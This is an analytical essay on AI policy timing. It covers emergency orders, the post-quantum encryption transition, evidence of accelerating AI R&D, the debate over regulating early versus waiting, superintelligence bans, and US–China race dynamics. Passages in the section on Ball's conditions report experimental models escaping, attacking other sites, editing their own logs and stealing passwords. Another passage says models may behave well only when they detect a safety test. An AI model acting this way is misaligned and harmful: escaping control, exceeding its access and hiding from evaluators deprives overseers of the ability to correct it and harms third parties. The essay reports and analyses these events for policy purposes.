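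Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and issued the order under powers never designed for AI, without due process for the company. Someone could agree with him and still think the order was justified. An emergency power like this has a very short lead time only because legislators passed the underlying law years earlier, and the less that law fits the new problem, the more likely a court is to strike the order down.

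The government can make requests of companies without any legal power. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. On 29 September, after a run of safety failures, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which leaves enforcement to the companies. ARI says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

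Even voluntary arrangements can take months. After Mythos appeared in April, the White House considered making companies prove their models safe before release. The order it issued in June only invited them to submit models for testing.

Congress has been slower and has still not enacted a frontier AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would give the federal testing centre, CAISI, $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) noted that eleven AI bills had made it through committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of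 agreement partly to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

Officials can issue orders and requests in days or weeks, while general laws have taken years in Europe and the United States. China is a partial exception. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Ministries, rather than the legislature, issued these rules, which mostly cover services offered to the public. They show that a government can make general rules quickly when few people can block them, but the lack of opposition also makes mistakes harder to catch.

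### Replacing the world's encryption

The response to the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 combined a very short lead time with a very long one. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased models, on the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, American security agencies said AI companies had also disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

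The agencies said in a joint statement the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The mixture of urgency and reassurance confused people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the government and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December to avoid causing the same confusion again. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some current encryption, and said these don't affect the new standards.

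The agencies could give practical advice within days because the replacement already existed. The US standards institute had started looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. Those eight years of work were aimed at quantum computers, but they were just as useful against the threat from AI mathematicians.

Installing the new standards takes much longer. An executive order of June 2026 requires organisations to protect their most important systems with the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). If the two companies have judged the danger correctly, the official timetable is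 several years too slow for some systems.

Some of the loss may already be irreversible. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and switching to stronger encryption later won't protect messages they have already copied.

### Is AI research speeding up?

All the starting dates above depend on how fast AI is improving, and the best recent evidence on that conflicts. For its November 2026 assessment, METR had unusual access to Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

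Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Given all the evidence they saw, METR's staff would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. They guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

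METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so these figures don't mean that AI now runs Anthropic's research. Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to messier work, which has no predetermined right answer. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers this finding significant despite the limits of the data.

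By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month earlier, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Yet in late November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

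Both findings could be true, since two companies can use AI differently and Google's question was about the whole process of producing a model. Outsiders can't easily check either finding, because Google assessed itself and Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR relied on most.

A government that watched only public models would have struggled to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the public data fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, but that data from internal models rule this out. Companies can be slow to recognise the change too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in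 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are also becoming less informative. When models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how quickly they are improving, so a trigger tied to it may fire late.

### How the deadlines depend on the pace

Suppose a dangerous capability is four years away at the old pace. If progress runs k times as fast, the capability arrives in 4/k years. The table applies METR's range to a law that takes two years to put in place and a testing agency that takes one, assuming a government starts both today.

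| Pace compared with before | Months until the capability | Two-year law | One-year testing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no acceleration) | 48 | 24 months to spare | 36 months to spare |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 34 | 10 months to spare | 22 months to spare |
| 1.9× (Anthropic) | 25 | 1 month to spare | 13 months to spare |
| 3× (high end) | 16 | 8 months late | 4 months to spare |

The four-year figure is invented, and a doubling on benchmarks need not halve the time to a particular dangerous skill. The table also assumes a constant pace. If AI is causing most of the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. If the pace started at twice the old speed and doubled every year, developers would make four years' worth of progress at the old speed in about 15 months, and the law would come nine months late.

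The time governments have depends on the fastest developer, because one company is enough to produce the capability. If METR is right about Anthropic, steady progress at Google would give governments no extra time. Google's finding would be reassuring only if progress were also steady at its rivals, or if METR had mistaken better benchmark scores for faster progress.

The pace of progress after automation matters as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff, which starts with automation, would last about 18 months. A government that waited for automation before acting would have its testing agency six months before takeoff ended and its two-year law six months after. A law at the EU's pace would arrive nearly four years after takeoff ended. For most of takeoff, the government would have to rely on emergency orders and whatever it had prepared beforehand. In a ten-year takeoff, all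 of these measures could be in place well before the end, although if Barnett is right, some options would already be gone by then.

### American elections and Chinese legislation

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. Bills still pending when the old Congress ends will expire, so their sponsors must reintroduce them. If a bill introduced in January moved as quickly as SB 53, it would bind companies in early 2028, just after the fast forecast and about a year before Kokotajlo's median. To become law, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

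A federal law could even leave a temporary gap in regulation. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI development, while CAISI would need time to write its own rules and license auditors. If the suspension began before CAISI was ready, companies would have fewer duties during the period that would be most dangerous under the fast forecast. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but wants a much narrower suspension.

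Oversight can change much sooner, because committee chairs can order companies to hand over documents without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment. Hearings and subpoenas wouldn't limit what any company may do, but they could show legislators within months which row of the table they are in, and would do far less harm than guessing wrong.

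China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The announcement is not yet binding, but China's record with generative AI suggests that rules could follow within months if its leaders wanted them to. Rules that covered training as well as public services would give Chinese officials practice in inspecting their own developers, a skill needed for an agreement with the United States. But the rules would not give either country a way to check on the other, so the lead time of one to two years for chip verification would remain.

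## Should governments restrict AI now or wait for stronger evidence?

Long lead times are a reason to begin early, but a legislature that does so has to decide what to restrict while it still knows little about the technology. Most people in this debate support some preparation, but they disagree about whether governments should limit developers before there is clear evidence of catastrophic danger.

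### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 as premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepts that dangerous models might arrive soon. But he argues that if legislators wait for evidence, they can write a bill that fits the real danger, and Congress, which he thinks is better suited to the job than a state, is more likely to act. In his view, legislating earlier means guessing, and it sets a precedent for regulating other new technologies on speculation. AI research has also stalled before, just when many researchers thought human-level AI was close.

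Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived, it would be too late. Ball answers that they are right only if three things are all true:

1. Models leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at around $500 million in damage.
2. Nobody controls those models. A developer might publish a frontier model's weights from the start, a company that keeps its weights private might control the model badly, open developers such as Meta and Mistral might copy the private companies and publish something equally dangerous, or a malicious group might build its own.
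3. Governments stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first condition the most believable because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that has only just learned to hack could do great harm. He thought the other two were unlikely. A company that had spent billions on a model, with investors and the world watching, wouldn't knowingly publish a catastrophic one. A private developer can see what its customers are doing and cut them off. American governments also move fast when they feel threatened, as they did in the pandemic, and he thought that in an extreme case the federal government could seize a laboratory's computers under the Defense Production Act.

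The three conditions are less demanding than they sound, because the second holds if any one of its four routes opens. If each route had a 15 per cent chance and they were independent, at least one would open 48 per cent of the time. The conditions also tend to occur together, because a sudden leap gives companies less time to improve their controls and governments less time to react. If each condition has a 40 per cent chance and they are independent, all three hold about 6 per cent of the time. If a leap still has a 40 per cent chance but raises the chance of each of the other two to 70 per cent, all three hold about 20 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but even a 6 per cent chance would justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

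### Locking in the wrong political order

Ball later argued that a bad rule could limit the choices available afterwards. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He doubted that an AI would turn on humanity, and worried more that companies would grow so large that ordinary people and governments had no power over them. Freely available models might prevent this by spreading the technology widely. A rule written to stop rogue AI could make such models too costly to release, and so concentrate power in the way Ball fears. He also said that open models might turn out to be terrible, and that nobody yet knows enough to choose.

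Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarises the danger as locking in the wrong problem, the wrong tools or the wrong institutions. Ball's example is an AI that can learn new skills on the job. Developers might achieve this by letting a model process an enormous amount of text at once, in which case it could be governed much like today's models. Or they might let the model update its own weights, in which case a test before release would no longer describe the model a month later. Legislators who passed a comprehensive law now would have to guess which design developers will use.

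Ball makes exceptions where the problem is well defined. He approved of preparing new encryption against quantum computers because the threat was close to a mathematical certainty and the solution was clear. He also changed his mind about frontier AI laws. About a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and Ball concluded that capabilities would climb quickly. He supported the milder SB 53 the next year. In 2026 he joined OpenAI to build a team working on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has a professional interest in the question that he didn't have when he made these arguments.

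### Rules that aim at an older technology

In *A Moving Target*, Anton Leicht explains why even careful rules tend to fit AI poorly. The drafters of the EU AI Act began by regulating particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became the main concern, the drafters added late provisions for them, including compute thresholds and pre-release requirements. Developers then found that they could improve a model by using more computation to answer each question, and they began releasing models in frequent, small updates. Training thresholds and pre-release checks were poorly suited to these practices, so officials had to adjust the rules again through a Code of Practice.

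Leicht thinks that within a year, SB 1047's compute thresholds would no longer have reliably identified the leading models. Ball tried to keep a similar threshold, of 10²⁶ operations, out of SB 53, and told 80,000 Hours that people would regret using it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding the problem by regulating large developers as companies instead of trying to define dangerous models or uses.

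Leicht doubts that officials can instead work out which technology is coming next. They can learn little from chip purchases, because the same chips suit many methods. Effects on jobs or crime are easier to see, but a new method can raise capabilities so suddenly that these effects come too late to be a useful warning. Leicht recognises that this is awkward for anyone who wants to wait. He supports transparency rules and opposed the moratorium on state laws, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to write comprehensive regulation.

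A rule written early can fail to cover the technology that later matters. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 because record companies feared perfect digital copies. The Act required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies and their makers to pay royalties, but it exempted computers. After portable MP3 players appeared, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Act didn't cover them, partly because they copied music from computer hard drives. The Act therefore gave record companies very little protection, but it also did little to hold back MP3 players.

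American nuclear regulation did more lasting damage, according to its critics. Officials wrote the licensing rules for large water-cooled reactors, which made other designs harder to approve. In 2019 Congress ordered the regulator to write rules that would suit any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though regulation was only partly responsible, because high building costs, weak growth in electricity demand and the Three Mile Island accident also discouraged buyers. Meanwhile, utilities kept burning coal, whose smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents do. Regulators tightened many of these rules after gaining experience with reactors, so the case is stronger evidence that rules can last a long time than that acting early is dangerous.

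### Ball's three conditions in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos looks like the leap in Ball's first condition. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that by March 2026 Anthropic had stumbled on the hacking ability of a nation state. But people in the industry told Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, that the model was good and useful but not magical. By August, Bilge (2026) reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models.

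However, there were signs of rapid progress before Mythos. AI agents were already doing hours of programming work in 2025, and Ball had seen o1 as a warning in 2024. METR's findings at Anthropic also fit fast, continuous progress better than a sudden jump, so there was a warning, but few people had access to it.

On control, two of Ball's four routes have stayed closed. The leading American companies still keep their best models private, and nobody has reported a criminal group training a frontier model. The route through open developers is less firmly closed than he expected. He was thinking of Meta and Mistral, but by July 2026 Chinese open-weight models were competitive enough for the Trump administration to consider restricting them. According to Masnick, Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions, which OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

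Events have most undermined Ball's position on the remaining route, poor control by private companies. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame badly designed experiments for cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Yudkowsky and his co-authors date the first escapes at OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that models have also edited their own logs and stolen passwords, sometimes without anyone asking them to.

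Ball had expected companies to notice customers who misused their models and close their accounts. But the models behind these attacks were still in testing, so there was no customer account to close. A law that applied only from release would not have covered them either, though a law about how developers run their companies might have. The failures fell well short of what Ball meant by a catastrophe. OpenAI's runaway agents didn't stay loose permanently, because each group ended and the company started again.

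His third condition, government indifference, has mostly not come true, at least in the United States. Officials acted when frightened, as Ball expected, and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models took effect within hours. But he had also hoped that evidence would produce a better law, and Congress still hasn't passed one. He was wrong to expect that officials would know what to ask for. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that the administration has in effect created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration.

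Governments can also fail to act because they haven't been told about incidents. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the attacks had been worse than the company first implied. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving the software library RubyGems, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of an Australian health portal. This may be partly because the reporting duty depends on a disputed definition. Ball's argument depends on governments seeing the evidence within his 6 to 18 months, but companies hold most of it.

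### The case for prohibition now

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, draws the opposite conclusion from the same year's events. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Miotti considers the hacking a minor problem compared with what the companies say they are building, an AI far more capable than people. Miotti argues that nobody knows how to control such an AI and that work on the problem is falling further behind. Even if one company solved it, nothing would stop another from going ahead without the solution.

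Much like Barnett, Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban today, but that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, reaches the same conclusion in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He recalls that some scientists feared the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and that they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, and leading AI scientists warn that the danger is real.

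In Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defends a less absolute rule. His ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it. He says societies learned to make cars safe by letting people crash them, but don't take that approach with hydrogen bombs. He would make companies prove that a powerful system is safe, as drug companies must for their drugs. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues for acting even earlier, because a model may recognise a safety test and behave well for it, and thieves can steal a model that its developer has decided not to release.

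U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

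Ball's main objection in the debate is that a legal definition of superintelligence will also cover things people want. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify. Tegmark thinks a law can avoid the problem by listing unacceptable harms and leaving companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball replies that a general-purpose system has no fixed set of harms, and that threatened industries would soon add job losses to any list. He also thinks researchers have to build parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and that if only an approved group could do that, the ban would create a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the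 world.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government has declined. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justifies this by saying that Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the power and data centres to build one and its copyright law forbids training a frontier model. He told an audience he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). He may be right about Britain, but these limits don't stop anyone from building a superintelligence elsewhere.

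### Are early mistakes easier to correct?

Supporters of a ban often argue that restricting AI too late is a worse mistake than restricting it too early. Governments can lift an early restriction, and the world gets the benefits later, but if they act too late they may never get another chance. Tegmark would rather have a safe superintelligence in 20 years than an unsafe one in three.

The first weakness in this argument is that legislators don't reliably repeal bad rules. The Audio Home Recording Act is still law, and nuclear developers have waited decades for licensing rules that fit their designs. AI rules have so far been easier to change. The EU revised its Act several times and has postponed parts of it, and California replaced a failed bill with a milder one within a year. But these rules mostly required testing and disclosure. If a prohibition were backed by prison sentences and a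 cabinet department, officials' jobs would depend on it, and politicians would fear being blamed if they lifted it and something went wrong.

Lifting a ban also wouldn't bring back anyone who had died in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everybody, building it at once gives people a longer expected life than never building it when

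(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

These figures count only people alive today and compare building superintelligence now with never building it. They are a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a few years' delay, which is often the best choice in Bostrom's fuller models when the initial risk is high. Tegmark would add that much of the medical benefit doesn't need superintelligence. Narrow systems already predict the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars could prevent many of the million or more road deaths each year. The lives lost to his ban would therefore be those that only superintelligence could have saved, and nobody knows how many that is.

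A country that restricts its own AI development may also lose its lead and be unable to regain it by changing the law, which is why Miotti and MIRI want an international agreement. That works if China joins, but otherwise an American ban could leave the most dangerous research to a government less willing to stop, and that mistake would be hard to correct.

A failed early attempt to regulate AI can cause later attempts to fail too. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the first campaigns for AI rules damaged later ones. To win support for strict rules, campaigners had to describe dangers that did not yet exist. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were an immediate threat, and when studies found little current risk, the campaigners lost credibility. Rules also cause paperwork and delays immediately, while the disasters they prevent would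 have happened years later. The opponents of California's SB 1047 got to know one another and learned which arguments worked, so Leicht expected them to be stronger next time. But California then passed SB 53 against much less opposition, though it had to drop the strictest parts of SB 1047.

The asymmetry still matters, because extinction is far worse than a bad law and can't be reversed. If a catastrophe were a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary ban, a ban that lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point would be worthwhile. But a ban could raise that chance if it gave the lead to a more reckless rival, or failed so badly that voters refused to support another. The severity of the catastrophe would then be a reason against the ban.

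### The disagreements that decide the question

Whether to act now or wait depends largely on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, because nothing about the human level makes progress stop there. Ball expects automated research to speed up progress but to run short of computing power and big ideas, with diminishing returns from each line of work. Leicht acknowledges that his case for waiting gets weaker if capabilities jump without harmful but survivable incidents first. The incidents of 2026 were survivable and gave some warning, which supports his case so far. But they involved models that people could still shut down, and the companies plan to hand AI most of the work of building its successors within about two years, so one year of survivable incidents is weak evidence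 about what happens after that.

People also disagree about how long a mistaken rule would last. Someone who thinks legislators will fix a bad rule in two years can support an early one on fairly thin evidence, while someone who expects it to last thirty years, as parts of nuclear licensing have, will want much more evidence. How long a mistake lasts also depends on the type of rule, since an agency can change a compute threshold in months if the law lets it, but abolishing a department or leaving a treaty takes far longer. Ball's fear of lock-in is therefore a better argument against the Sanders bill than against SB 53, and he has used it roughly that way.

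The last disagreement is about how quickly governments act when frightened. Ball allowed them 6 to 18 months. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, so a similar law could be in force within 18 months but not within 6, and SB 53 restricts very little. A government can issue an emergency order within hours. If a model became dangerous and escaped within six months, an order would probably be the only restriction to take effect in time, and it would work only on copies the developer still controlled.

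## Can early government attention make the outcome worse?

Governments have to notice the danger from advanced AI before they can respond to it, but early attention could also make the outcome worse. A president who learns that superintelligence may be possible could try to prevent it or try to build it before China does. If building it is more tempting, the world could end up worse off than if the government had never heard of superintelligence.

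### The awareness curve

The world's chance of avoiding catastrophe may fall and then rise as the American government becomes more aware of superintelligence. While officials hardly think about it, the chance is moderate, because they may still slow AI for ordinary reasons such as jobs. If they grasp that superintelligence could make a country militarily dominant, but not how dangerous it would be to build, they race to build it and the chance falls. If they understand the danger too, they hold back, and the chance is at its highest. People in AI safety call the dip in the middle the "AGI awakeness valley of doom", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

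A government could come to slow AI by three routes.

| Route | Why the government slows AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| General public worries | Voters fear for their jobs, or object to fraud, deepfakes and harm to children | The rules cover products on sale but not models that companies use in-house |
| Fear of extinction | Leaders or voters come to see AI itself as the danger | People blame an AI disaster on terrorists, China or poor engineering |
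| National security | Officials decide that any superintelligence, even an American one, would endanger the country | Officials think they can win, or suspect China of hiding a project |

Public worries and fear of extinction can both lead officials to address AI's risks while they know little about the military advantage it could offer. In the valley, once officials recognize that advantage, only the national security argument can still persuade them. That argument can easily fail because it is long and officials have to accept several disputable steps.

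### When the threat is a rival country

Political scientists call an issue securitised when people come to treat it as a matter of survival and so accept measures they would normally reject. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on AI and national security, shows that whether this happens doesn't depend only on how many people die. If smoke from a country's new coal power station kills ten people a year across the border, nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the station, but if the country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option.

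Leaders who see AI as a threat to humanity might agree to a treaty or a halt, while those who see Chinese AI as a threat to the nation are more likely to choose secrecy, subsidies and speed. Even if the latter know just as much about the risk of losing control, they will find it hard to justify any time spent on safety if they believe a few months' delay could be fatal.

The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to make states treat something as a threat to all humanity, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. The attempts tended to fail when great powers treated the issue as one of national security instead. The four that at least partly succeeded concerned the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. This pattern suggests that framing matters, but the framing may be partly a result of the technology. The chemicals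 that damaged the ozone layer could not help a country win a war, so governments had little reason to see the issue as a rivalry.

Securitisation also lets a government act fast, because people tolerate emergency measures, but it makes slowing down later harder. Once leaders have told the public that the nation's survival depends on winning, they appear to be surrendering if they pause.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

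Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, made the clearest case for a government-led race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could disable its missiles.

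Safety is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a lead. He thinks developers may have to pause for perhaps six months during takeoff to make sure they can control their systems. A country could pause that long and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other caught up.

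In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that private companies are unfit to develop superintelligence because they can't keep out Chinese spies, and because no chief executive should command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks regulation would be too slow during takeoff, when the situation could change every week, and he expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical blog post, describes this as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, but Aschenbrenner thinks it could work through defence contracts, with companies later free to develop civilian uses. He would also share the peaceful benefits with countries that agreed not to build their own superintelligence.

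He presents this mainly as a prediction. He thinks the government will step in anyway, so the timing is what matters. If it waits until takeoff, spies will already have the secrets and the weights. If it starts a couple of years earlier, it has time to improve security, brief officials and combine the companies' research. On this view, early attention improves the outcome even if it leads to a race.

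The idea has had some official support. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports the security argument, judging that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on leaders being willing to stop when they are ahead. In *AI 2027*, the company's lead is two months, and the committee deciding whether to stop is nearly evenly split. A longer lead would make stopping easier, but officials who had spent years and trillions of dollars on winning might still refuse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that any government project keep checking whether it is on track to control its systems, and remain able to abandon rapid development if it isn't. This would at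 least let a cautious president slow the project down.

### Why the same logic could favour restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premises but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States gains no lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack the data centres.

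China might not try to stop a US project if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could try to hide its project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race would be dangerous too. The winner's advantage would be decisive only if capabilities rose very suddenly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of the AI. Even if people kept control, the few in charge could use the same power against democracy at home.

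They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p,

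which is true if p is above about 11 per cent. But suppose officials see only the prize and think that winning alone is worth 12. Racing is then worth 12p + (1 − p), which is more than 10p for every value of p. A government in the valley would therefore race even if it were certain that China would hold back.

A government that fully understands the danger may still race if it distrusts its rival. In another of their examples, American officials think building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider as bad as the disaster, so they build it. If verification cut that 20 per cent to 5, they would hold back, even though they had learned nothing new about AI. Awareness alone may not be enough to get a government out of the valley.

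Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification would be enough, because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if training moved to smaller sites, so a government that recognised the danger late might be unable to check on its rival.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats between states, rather than trust, to restrain AI development. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and an American Manhattan Project because China could see it from space and wouldn't let it finish. They expect states to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate them, first by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the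 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could postpone superintelligence.

This kind of deterrence works only if both governments are paying attention, because one has to understand superintelligence well enough to threaten the other's project, and the other has to expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and to build data centres far from cities. If one government started paying attention several years before the other, it might be close to building superintelligence by the time its rival noticed, and the rival might attack without warning.

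Even if both sides are alert, the threats could start the war they are meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if countries protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Both arguments for restraint assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. If AI instead strengthens countries gradually as it spreads through their economies, both the case for a crash programme and the security argument for stopping one are weaker.

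### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

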